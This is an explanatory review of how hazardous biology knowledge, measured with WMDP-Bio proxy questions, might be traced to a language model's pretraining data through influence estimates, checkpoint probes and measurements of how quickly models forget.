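# Tracing hazardous knowledge in a language model to its pretraining data

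## What it means to trace knowledge to training data

Training data attribution means trying to identify which parts of a model's training data produced a given behavior. A language model that answers questions about dangerous pathogens learned to do so from text. If its developer kept that text and a record of the order in which the model was trained on it, someone can look for the passages responsible. The results could help the developer decide what to leave out of the next model's training data and what to do about a model that already has the knowledge. However, "responsible" can mean several things, and which documents count depends on the meaning used.

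### How pretraining works

A language model acquires much of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is close to zero if the model was nearly certain of the right token and large if it was nearly certain of a wrong one. No one labels the facts in the text, but training to reduce the loss teaches the model facts that help it predict. For example, a model gets a lower loss on the last word of "the capital of Norway is Oslo" if it has learned that Oslo is the capital.

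Training proceeds in steps. At each step the model processes a batch, a set of text sequences from the training data, and the training program computes the gradient of the average loss: the direction of change in the model's weights that would raise the loss fastest. The program then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. In the simplest version,

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ gₜ

where θₜ stands for the weights after step t, gₜ for the gradient on that step's batch, and ηₜ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Developers vary the learning rate over the run, usually lowering it towards the end, so the same document can move the weights by different amounts depending on when it arrives. Most optimisers, the algorithms that carry out the update, also keep running averages of earlier gradients and use them to scale each new step. Those averages make up the optimiser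 state.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one training step, ideally with the optimiser state. The data order is the sequence in which the model read the training text, and a data window is the text it read between two checkpoints. A developer who has all of these can restart training from a checkpoint and repeat a stretch of it, with or without changes to the text. Even research runs use a lot of text. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, without trying to match the best models of that size. With 500 evenly spaced checkpoints, each window of such a run would hold 1.1 billion tokens.

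### Hazardous knowledge and its proxies

Hazardous knowledge here means knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, reasoned that publishing a list of such knowledge with an answer key would help attackers, so they wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or is a component of it. Their biology questions, WMDP-Bio, are widely used as a hazardous-knowledge proxy, which tests knowledge that is safe to ask about in public in place of the hazardous knowledge itself.

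Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) repeats this caution for the chemistry questions, on which the Beam model scored 62.4% and the best model in the comparison scored 78.2%. The gap is a difference in recall on a multiple-choice test, and it does not establish that someone could do more with the higher-scoring model.

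A proxy item has to meet fewer requirements when it is used for tracing. It needs a definite answer whose first appearance in training can be dated. It remains an assumption that findings about proxy items also hold for dangerous ones. This assumption is more plausible when both kinds of text come from similar sources and appear about equally often.

In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (quoted in O'Brien and colleagues). Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. A developer who knew which documents the knowledge came from could filter them out of the next training run while keeping the rest of the biology data, or return to a checkpoint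 that predates them. Knowing the source could also help the developer find better examples for unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that repairs to finished models have proved brittle, whereas a developer who watches a behaviour form can still change the data before the behaviour is established.

### Three questions about one fact

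Suppose, as a harmless example, that twenty documents in a model's training data state that the fictional botanist Ada Verlinden was born in Ghent, and the trained model answers "Ghent" when asked for her birthplace. Tracing this fact to the training data could mean finding the documents that state it, the documents that changed the model's answer, or the documents that would have to be removed for the model never to learn it.

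Text search can find the documents that state the fact without access to the model's weights. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that matches passages of a model's output word for word against trillions of tokens of training text in real time. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish this corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which concerns how the data shaped the model.

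The documents that changed the model's answer form a different list. Any of the twenty that the model saw after it had learned the fact may have changed almost nothing. Texts that never mention Verlinden's birth may have helped, such as a history of the Verlinden family of Ghent nurserymen, or thousands of other biographies from which the model learned what sort of word follows "was born in". *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) lends some support to the point about biographies. In its controlled experiments with fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), a model could learn a fact in one form of request, learn separately how to answer other forms, and reuse that skill across facts.

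Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) posed the problem of fact tracing in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. Fact tracing means finding the training examples from which a model learned an assertion. They scored each method by whether it retrieved the texts that state the assertion. BM25, a keyword-ranking formula that doesn't use the model, scored higher than the model-based methods.

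Experiments in *TRAK* (2023), which introduced an attribution method of that name, then cast doubt on the scoring itself. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on short abstracts, selected questions it then answered correctly, and repeated the fine-tuning without some of the abstracts. Removing every abstract that stated one of the facts, according to the benchmark's labels, lowered accuracy by only 12%, compared with 10% for abstracts selected with BM25 and 34% for those selected with TRAK. Missing labels may explain part of this. The model may also have combined facts from separate texts or learned patterns of wording. For example, a sentence calling a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" can help with a question about someone from Korea.

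The same split appears in pretraining. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, took an 8-billion-parameter model at the end of pretraining, trained it for one more step on a single text, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Sentences that state the fact raised it by 0.52% on average, and sentences picked by their gradient-based method raised it by 0.90%. For a question about a man's native language, one of the picked sentences said only that he was born in Amsterdam. The test is biased against sentences that state the fact, because another statement of a fact the model has already learned changes little, even if earlier statements had a large effect. Chang and colleagues also found that, for larger models and later in training, the influential texts were more likely to state the fact.

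Neither list shows which documents would have to be removed to keep the model from learning Verlinden's birthplace. Deleting all twenty statements may not be enough. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its food, although no training document stated the city's real name. This took about 5,000 examples per city, and the ability was unreliable across the paper's other tasks, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures. Still, a developer could redact every statement of a hazardous fact and leave evidence for it scattered through harmless text.

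### Removing one document, removing many

To find out what was necessary, one has to compare the model with another that never read the documents. Write D for the whole training set, θ(D) for the weights that training on D produces, and f for the loss on the question about Verlinden. The effect of removing a single document z is

E(z) = f(θ(D without z)) − f(θ(D))

and the effect of removing a group of documents S is

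E(S) = f(θ(D without S)) − f(θ(D)).

A positive value means that the loss is higher without the text, so the text helped. Training is partly random because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that averages over this randomness: the probability of a right answer from models trained with the example, minus the probability from models trained without it.

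Suppose for simplicity that the model answers correctly whenever it has read at least five of the twenty statements, and that a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one 0. Removing any one document leaves nineteen statements, so each document has an effect of 0, and the twenty effects add up to 0. Removing all twenty has an effect of 1, as does removing any of the 4,845 possible sets of sixteen. No single document is necessary for the correct answer, and there is no unique set that must be removed to prevent it. If the Ghent nurserymen are enough for a correct guess, even removing all twenty has no effect.

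The sum can also be too high. *TRAK* gives the example of a question asking which country has the largest pyramid. If one text places the pyramid in Giza, another places Giza in Egypt, and the model has no other source, removing either text makes it lose the answer. Each removal alone has an effect of 1, so the sum is 2, but removing both texts also has an effect of 1.

Retraining a large model once per document is impractical, so researchers estimate the effects of removal with influence scores, and they usually score a group by adding up its members' scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of retraining. How much this matters depends on whether the scores are used to estimate the size of an effect or to rank groups. In *On the Accuracy of Influence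 Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed coherent groups of up to a quarter of the training data from simple classifiers on five data sets. The estimates mostly understated the true effects, sometimes by a lot, but ranked the groups nearly correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The paper also shows that this agreement need not hold in general. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) report that related examples generally act as a group, with a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

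In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a 152-million-parameter language model on web text and four kinds of synthetic arithmetic. Influence scores for individual blocks of worked examples averaged close to zero, because strongly helpful blocks offset strongly harmful ones. But when the researchers deleted all the worked examples from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of text at random. The comparison is loose, because the scores covered 100 steps while the deletion covered eight passes over the data, and the worked examples shared the test's format. Still, anyone who looked only at the average score would have judged the worked examples dispensable. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also warns that influence estimates are approximations, not definitive evidence about any individual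 example.

### The recent-window hypothesis

The effect of removing a document also depends on what stays fixed when the model is retrained. Retraining on reshuffled data tests how the document affects a typical run, while keeping the original data order tests how it affected one particular model. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate these two effects. A developer with saved checkpoints and a known data order can study the effect on a particular model, one stretch of training at a time.

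The acquisition point is the first checkpoint from which the model answers an item correctly and keeps doing so. The hypothesis under test is that data in the window just before that point caused the knowledge. This has some initial plausibility because the model lacked the answer at one checkpoint and had it at the next, with only one window of text between them. Data from later in training also has a larger influence on a model's behaviour, according to Biderman and colleagues. If the hypothesis holds, the search in a run like the one described above shrinks from 550 billion tokens to about one billion.

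*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test such a claim. Researchers start from the checkpoint before the window, with its optimiser state, and find the documents in the window that match the item. They alter those documents to remove the suspected information, train over the altered window, and compare the resulting checkpoint with the original. A drop in accuracy shows that the text they altered was a cause, but there may be others, as there were in the paper's case studies.

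The hypothesis can be true in a weak sense but false in a strong one. Suppose the model reads four of the twenty statements about Verlinden early in the run and the fifth in the window just before the acquisition point. Deleting the fifth keeps the model from answering at the end of that window, so the window does contain a cause. But the four earlier statements contributed as much, and the model will still learn the fact when it reads the next statement. The recent window contains the whole cause only if the model has forgotten most of what it learned from earlier text. Deleting text there keeps the knowledge out permanently only if the rest of the training data contains too little to teach it again.

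## Dating when the knowledge appears

To test the recent-window hypothesis, a developer first has to find out when the model acquired the knowledge. The developer can do this with a probe, a fixed set of questions that a script puts to one checkpoint after another. The wording, the order of the options and the scoring rule have to stay the same throughout. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, cites work in which formatting and the choice of worked examples changed accuracy on a task by as much as 80%.

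The probe yields a grid with a row for each question and a column for each checkpoint, and each question gets its own acquisition point. The total score can't supply these dates because it combines gains and losses. A rise from 40% to 45% on 868 questions means 43 more right answers, but the model may have gained 80 and lost 37. The dates are only as precise as the checkpoint spacing. With 500 checkpoints over a run like that of O'Brien and colleagues, neighbouring checkpoints are about 262 training steps apart. A developer can save computing time by testing every twentieth checkpoint and then testing the skipped ones wherever an answer changed, but this can miss a fact that the model learned and forgot between two tested checkpoints.

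### WMDP-Bio and its shortcuts

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option questions on six topics: dual-use virology, biological weapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics (rebuilding viruses from their genetic sequence), research that makes pathogens more transmissible or virulent, viral vectors (viruses used to carry genes into cells), and developments that could widen access to pathogens. Li and colleagues had specialists write the questions, drawing on published papers, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Li and colleagues did not say which paper each question came from, so the benchmark can't be used to check whether a tracing method has found the right source.

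A model can answer many of the questions without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then showed three language models the options without the questions, and the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three picked the right option for 405 of the questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing.

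Removing those 405 questions leaves the robust subset of 868, whose answers are harder to guess. Based on their scores, the three models would still get about 34%, 29% and 27% of it right from the options alone. A score of 34% on the robust subset is therefore weak evidence of knowledge.

The cloze version goes further by showing the model only the question, without the options. A program calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusted for length, and counts the highest-scoring one as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer, which left 1,076. Two models they had trained on filtered data scored about 34% and 35% on the robust subset, but their scores on the cloze version were close to chance, at 24% and 27%.

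The two formats can also rank models differently, as some of O'Brien and colleagues' results show:

| Model | All questions | Robust subset | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their unfiltered 6.9B model | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Gemma-3 4B scores nine points higher than the unfiltered model on the robust subset and ties with it on the cloze version. Llama beats Tulu in one format and loses to it in the other. The two formats use different sets of questions, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but some of the gap between models on the multiple-choice questions probably reflects skill with that format.

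### Accuracy, probability and free completion

A developer can take three readings from the same checkpoint. The simplest is accuracy. In the usual lettered format, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes for the chemistry questions, the model's answer to a question x is the letter with the highest probability:

answer = argmax over ℓ in {A, B, C, D} of log p(ℓ | x)

The first measure records only which option the model ranked highest. The second is the log-probability of the right answer, which shows how close the model was to choosing it. The third is free completion, in which the model writes its own answer and a person or program marks it.

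Accuracy can jump while the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly. Suppose a cloze probe tests four candidate cities for Ada Verlinden's birthplace, and the correct answer is Ghent. At five successive checkpoints, the model gives Ghent a probability of 5%, 12%, 20%, 27% and 33%. It gives Brussels 25% each time and the other two cities less. The model's top answer is therefore wrong at the first three checkpoints and right at the last two, which makes the fourth checkpoint the acquisition point. But the log-probability of Ghent rose by 1.39 between the first and third checkpoints, and by only 0.30 between the third and fourth. About 82% of the rise up to the acquisition point happened before that last window, so searching only the training data from that window would miss the text responsible for most of the rise.

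The total score can jump in the same way if many questions cross the threshold at about the same time. Free completion makes the effect stronger when answers are long. If the model gets each of five tokens right with probability 0.5, it writes the whole answer correctly 3% of the time, compared with 59% of the time at probability 0.9.

All this follows from the scoring rules, and it does not show how often real jumps have this cause. No one appears to have published a curve of WMDP scores over a pretraining run, so it is unclear whether the WMDP-Bio score rises suddenly or gradually. O'Brien and colleagues report scores for finished models, and they stopped training at a length that brought the unfiltered model to about 50%. But they released intermediate checkpoints for most of their models, so other researchers could draw the curve.

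Log-probability can mislead too, because it can rise for reasons unrelated to the fact. Early in training a model may give little probability to any letter after "Answer:", and all four letters become more probable as it picks up the format. Dividing the right letter's probability by the total for the four letters removes this effect. In the cloze format, the model may simply have become more familiar with a technical name that appears in the answer. Gu and colleagues describe a correction for this, which compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:":

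score = ln P(answer | question) − ln P(answer | "Answer:")

One correction subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, so the score rises only if the question has come to make the answer more likely. Others divide the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters, because longer answers otherwise score lower than shorter ones. Gu and colleagues compared these options on 15 models and found that none was always best. Dividing by characters worked best for every model on one benchmark, and subtracting the log-probability without the question worked best for every model on another. For dating, choosing one correction in advance and keeping to it matters more than which one is chosen.

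Free completion comes closest to how people use a model, and it almost eliminates lucky guesses. It is also the hardest test for an early checkpoint. Gu and colleagues note that tasks that require generating text tend to give less useful signals early in training, which is one reason to use multiple choice. Many WMDP-Bio answers are full sentences, so graders would also have to decide which paraphrases count as correct.

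### Learning the fact before the format

A model trained to continue text may be able to complete "Ada Verlinden was born in" long before it can answer a multiple-choice question about her birthplace by choosing the letter C for Ghent. Gu and colleagues say that smaller models without instruction training need the completion format, called cloze, whereas larger ones can use letters. On a set of school science questions, Llama 3 8B scored 60% in a published cloze evaluation and 79% with letters, while Llama 2 13B scored 59% and 67%. The gap between the two models was 1 point with cloze and 12 points with letters.

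Most of this evidence compares finished models. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) instead compared the two formats within one training run, testing a 1.6-billion-parameter model repeatedly as it was adapted to Arabic. The paper concluded that the cloze format tracked improvement during pretraining more reliably. This supports using cloze for early checkpoints, but the paper tested one small model on general exam questions in one language, so it does not show how long the delay would be for WMDP-Bio.

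The run by O'Brien and colleagues shows how the multiple-choice format could distort a date. They included 8.4 billion tokens of instruction-following text in the last 50 billion tokens of training, partly to familiarize the model with the kind of task in the tests. The same stage contained about 11.5 billion tokens of academic papers. If the lettered score jumped during this stage, the model might have learned biology from the papers or learned to answer multiple-choice questions from the instruction data. Further training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the unfiltered model's robust score by only two points, so format was not much of an obstacle by the end of the run, but this result doesn't show whether it was one at checkpoints before the final stage.

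A developer can use control questions to tell whether a checkpoint lacks the knowledge or can't handle the lettered format. These questions use the same format but ask about facts that the model can already complete in plain text, such as the capital of Norway. If a checkpoint fails them, its wrong answers to biology questions are not evidence that it lacks the biology knowledge.

The curves for the two formats should also stay separate. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 models, follows the *OLMES* practice of testing a model in both formats and keeping the better score. That is sensible for comparing finished models, but over a series of checkpoints it would put a bend in the curve where the letter score overtook the cloze score, even if the model learned no new facts there.

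### Lucky answers

A model that guesses at random among four options is wrong with a probability of 3/4 at one checkpoint and right with a probability of 1/4 at the next. On the robust subset, the expected number of questions that turn from wrong to right is

868 × 3/4 × 1/4 ≈ 163

although the model has learned nothing. Requiring right answers at the next three checkpoints as well multiplies this by (1/4)³, which leaves about 2.5 questions.

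That figure is for a single pair of neighbouring checkpoints. Over 500 checkpoints, about 77% of the questions would have at least one run of four correct guesses. This is why the definition of an acquisition point requires the model to keep answering correctly. Applied strictly, however, that requirement can date a fact too late. Suppose a model has learned a fact but still answers wrongly at a random 5% of checkpoints. Its final unbroken run of correct answers will average only about 19 checkpoints, so the rule will place the acquisition point near the end of training, however early the model learned the fact. A looser rule might require correct answers at 90% of all later checkpoints. Nadkarni and colleagues have their own rule for when a model has "definitively learned" a fact.

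The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that guesses at different checkpoints are independent. Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all of their training, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may keep choosing the longest option, or the letter C, for many checkpoints.

Suppose, for example, that at each checkpoint the model repeats its previous answer 90% of the time and otherwise makes a new guess. About 16 questions then turn from wrong to right between two checkpoints, instead of 163, but about 13 of those 16 stay right at the next three checkpoints. The extra checks therefore remove about a fifth of the lucky answers, compared with 98% when guesses were independent. The 90% figure is invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real one from the grid of answers.

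Adding more checkpoints is therefore a poor way to rule out luck, and varying the question works better. If the right answer takes each position once across four versions of a question, a model that always picks C gets exactly one version right. Rewording the question and checking the cloze version also help, because a preference that produces a lucky answer in one version will often fail in another.

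### What the probe leaves out

Dating an answer does not identify its source, and the papers supplied with the benchmark are an incomplete guide to it. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, examined the collection of papers that Li and colleagues supply as a forget set, which gives examples of what an unlearning method should remove. For 92.9% of WMDP-Bio questions, at least one long word from the right answer appears in the collection. But many of these matches are coincidental, and *SHRED* concluded that a substantial share of WMDP questions across biology and cybersecurity depend on knowledge from outside the collection.

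The probe also doesn't measure most of what makes knowledge useful in practice. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP-Bio scores of 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b, two open models from 2025. On a test that asks models to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail, they scored 15.9% and 25.0%. Some of the difference is because that test isn't multiple choice.

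In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. Of these, 76 had only the internet, and 77 also had leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The groups did not differ significantly on any individual task either.

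So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. People with the models generally got further through the steps. In an analysis that pooled the tasks after the fact, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with the models (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). People had difficulty partly because the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required exact DNA sequences. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the result is not a reliable guide to how much current ones could help.

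Newer models show a similar gap on a smaller scale. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, all 13 open models tested scored above the reference figure for human experts on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. In a trial from the same report, 20 people without a science background each used one of two of these models to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory procedure, and 17 scored zero. The trial had no comparison group working without a model and involved no laboratory work, so it cannot show how much the models helped.

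WMDP-Bio tests facts, but practical help also requires troubleshooting and accurate, specific instructions. A model may learn to provide those at a different time, and from different documents, than it learns the facts.

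## How long one exposure keeps its effect

The recent-window hypothesis depends on how fast a model forgets, because text from earlier windows keeps contributing until its effect has faded.

### The jump and the decay

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this forgetting step by step. (This is Hoyeon Chang, not the Chang of the one-step influence test.) They used OLMo, a family of language models whose developers published the checkpoints, optimiser states and data order. They took checkpoints of models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights from about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens into training, then resumed training with 120 extra passages mixed into the ordinary batches. GPT-4 had written the passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so earlier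 training could not have included these facts.

The researchers trained the models on 40 of the passages once, on 40 of them ten times in identical form, and on 40 of them ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 steps between exposures. They then continued training for 1,500 steps without the passages. At each step, they gave the models sentences with the final phrase missing and recorded the log-probability of the correct phrase.

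After every exposure, the log-probability jumped, peaked within a few steps and then sank. The peak came slightly late because the optimiser's running averages keep applying a gradient after its batch has passed. The next exposure added another jump to whatever gain remained. The first jump was the largest, and the later ones were all about the same size. The jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model, but they did not grow as training went on.

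To describe the decay, Chang and colleagues defined retainability, the share of the gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ(t) is the log-probability of the right phrase at time t, ℓ_before is its value before the first reading, and ℓ_peak is its value at the peak after the last reading. A retainability of 1 means the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means it has lost all of it.

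Plotted against the logarithm of the elapsed training, retainability fell in nearly a straight line. The steepness of that line is the decay constant a:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For the 7-billion-parameter model in mid-training, *a* was 0.25 after ten identical copies. Each tenfold increase in elapsed training removed a quarter of the original gain, so the model forgot as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting is fast at first and then very slow, so a model can lose half of what it learned from a text within one data window and still keep some of the rest for dozens more.

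### From tokens to data windows

If the line continues, it reaches zero when the model has lost the entire gain. For the 1-billion-parameter model in mid-training, this would happen after about 40 billion tokens, or about 36 data windows if checkpoints are 1.1 billion tokens apart, as in the earlier example run. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it would happen after 105 billion tokens, or about 95 windows.

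These zero points apply to the combined gain from ten readings, since retainability compares the model with its state before the first reading. They are also extrapolations, because the researchers followed the forgetting for about 6.3 billion tokens and the two zero points lie about 6 and 17 times beyond the last measurement.

The fitted lines still allow a rough estimate of how much the last window contributes. Suppose that statements of a fact arrive evenly throughout a run and that the effect of each one fades along the fitted line, reaching zero after T₀ tokens. Adding up what remains of the statements in the last window, of length W, and dividing by what remains of all the statements gives

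share from the last window = (W / T₀) × (1 + ln(T₀ / W))

The table applies this to five of the conditions Chang and colleagues tested, with W at 1.1 billion tokens. "Mid-training" means 500 billion tokens into the run and "late" means 1.5 trillion.

| Condition | Zero point (tokens) | Gain left after one window | Share from the last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model, mid-training, identical copies | 40 billion | 37% | 13% |
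| 7B model, mid-training, identical copies | 105 billion | 49% | 6% |
| 7B model, mid-training, paraphrases, tested in new wording | 87 billion | 44% | 7% |
| 7B model, late, identical copies | 389 billion | 51% | 2% |
| 7B model, mid-training, identical copies, small batches | 2.8 billion | 13% | 76% |

In the first four conditions, the last window supplies between 2% and 13% of what the model has accumulated. A developer who searched only that window would miss most of the text that contributed. These shares depend on the extrapolation and on the assumption that the effect of a single reading fades in the same way as the effect of ten, but the errors would have to be very large for the last window to account for most of the total.

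In the fifth condition, the researchers cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. The zero point fell by a factor of 37 when measured in tokens, but only by a factor of about 2.3 when measured in steps, from roughly 25,000 to 10,800. This is probably because each step moves the weights by a similar distance whatever the batch size, so a run with small batches overwrites more per token. The comparison is not perfectly clean, since the small-batch runs also started with a fresh optimiser state. But it shows that a developer can't apply a zero point in tokens from one run to another with a different batch size.

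Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, found similarly fast forgetting in a very small model, with 100 million weights. They trained it on 500 billion tokens of web text, with no repeated text and a constant learning rate. At several checkpoints, they compared the loss on text from different points in training with the loss on text the model had never been trained on. The loss was lower on the training text, and this gap was largest about 0.15 billion tokens after the model trained on it. Most of the gap disappeared between 1 billion and 5 billion tokens after training on the text. The curves for checkpoints from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens overlapped, so forgetting was as fast late in training as early on.

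This result measures the effect of a single exposure more closely than the OLMo experiment does, because the model was trained on each text only once. In a model like this one, the last five windows would contain most of the text that still had a noticeable effect. However, the measure averages the loss over whole passages of ordinary text, and one surprising fact in a passage may fade at a different rate from the words around it. Larger models also retain more, as the next studies show.

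### Early text and late text

Several studies have tested whether a finished model retains more from text used late in training than from text used early, and their results seem to conflict. Most used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and published data and checkpoints. According to Biderman and colleagues, the 2023 paper that introduced Pythia tested the hypothesis that models would memorise later text more, and found no effect of position. Biderman, who also led the 2023 paper, now regards this as an initial null result that better methods overturned.

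Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, supplied one of those methods. A model's loss on a text can fall because the model read that text or because it became better at predicting text in general. To separate the two, they compared text the model had read at step g with text it never read:

effect of reading = (change in log-likelihood of the text read at step g) − (change in log-likelihood of the unread text)

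The researchers measured both changes from just before step g to a later checkpoint. They used 14,300 sequences from the training data and 2,000 that the models had not been trained on, and covered the first 95,000 steps of each Pythia model.

Immediately after the model trained on a text, the effect was stronger for text from early in training, and its size rose and fell with the learning rate. But at step 95,000 the most recent text had the strongest effect, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from many earlier stretches of training. These findings are consistent because a model learns more from each text early in training but then has more time to forget what it learned.

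*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) controlled when inserted text appeared in training. The models had 1 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens, with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted, some up to 256 times. One model received all the insertions in the first quarter of training, another in the last quarter, and others in the periods between. The first-quarter model had not memorised the insertions by the end of training, while the last-quarter model had memorised more than a model that received the same insertions spread over the whole run.

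Packing the insertions into a quarter of the run also put the repeated copies closer together, which may explain part of the lead over the model with evenly spread copies. The closer spacing can't explain the difference between the first and last quarters, because the copies were equally close in both. The result also fits the 40-billion-token zero point for OLMo's 1-billion-parameter model, because the effect of the first-quarter insertions had at least 75 billion more tokens of training to fade.

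A newer study, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), appears to support the opposite conclusion. It followed 32 sequences that occur more than five times in the training data and 32 that occur at most five times, all of which finished Pythia models could reproduce word for word, along with equal numbers of comparison sequences that the models had not memorised. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on the frequent sequences separated from that on the comparison sequences by step 256, and the loss on the rare ones by step 1,000, out of 143,000 steps. By step 10,000, the model's top guess was right for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences, almost twice the rate for the comparison sequences.

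This does not show that models retain early text better, because the researchers chose sequences that the finished model had memorised, which leaves out everything it learned early and then forgot. Early exposure also can't explain most of the early separation for the rare sequences. If five copies of a sequence lie at random places in the training data, the chance that the model has trained on any of them is only about 3% by step 1,000 and about 30% by step 10,000. The rare sequences that ended up memorised were probably easier to predict from the start, or similar to earlier training text. An early rise in the probability of an answer therefore need not come from any document that states the answer.

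Eichin and colleagues also found that updates from other training text tended to undo what the model had learned about frequent sequences, but on average hardly affected what it had learned about rare ones. They simulated these updates because Pythia's developers did not publish the optimiser states. If the finding is right, no single decay constant applies to every piece of knowledge, and some rare texts may keep their effect for much longer than the averages suggest.

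Studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Lesci and colleagues found an effect of position and the 2023 Pythia paper did not, which they suggest is due to the measure and the statistics, although they did not test this. In *Hubble*, an 8-billion-parameter model's loss on Wikipedia passages revealed memorisation after four copies, but a test of exact reproduction did not reveal it until sixteen. Eichin and colleagues also could not confirm exact reproduction for 10% to 20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between computer systems.

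The other apparent conflicts have different causes. Lesci and colleagues' two results concern different times in training, and the early memorisation in *Don't Forget!* results from how the researchers chose their sequences. The better-controlled studies that compare text from different positions in the data agree that later text has a larger effect on the finished model.

### Why steps are a poor clock

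A training step with a high learning rate overwrites more than a step with a low one, so the number of steps since a text was read does not fully measure how much has been overwritten. There was a sign of this in the OLMo experiment, where the 7-billion-parameter model forgot identical copies more slowly late in training (decay constant 0.20) than in the middle (0.25). By then, its learning rate was less than half its mid-training value. When Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same constant learning rate at every stage, the late model no longer forgot more slowly.

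Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured the loss of finished models on every training batch, in the order the models had read them. The resulting curves dipped where the models had retained the most. The position of the dip depended mainly on the learning rates and the weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every step.

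The optimiser's own update rule explains much of this. With learning rate ηᵢ at step i and weight decay λ, the update from step i enters the final weights with the coefficient

cᵢ = ηᵢ λ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁ λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂ λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

where T is the last step. The first part, ηᵢ λ, reflects how strongly the step changes the weights. The remaining factors show how much of the change survives, and they depend only on the learning rates still to come. Their product is close to exp(−λ × the sum of the later learning rates), so a better measure of a text's age is the sum of the learning rates since the model read it.

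With a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, the shrinkage removes about 26% of an update over the next 10,000 steps. With a learning rate a tenth as high, it removes only 3%. Later updates also change how the rest of the network uses the weights, so the coefficients alone overstate how much of early text's effect remains. Bergsma and colleagues corrected for this with a factor that grows during training, and their predicted curves then correlated with the measured ones at about 0.98.

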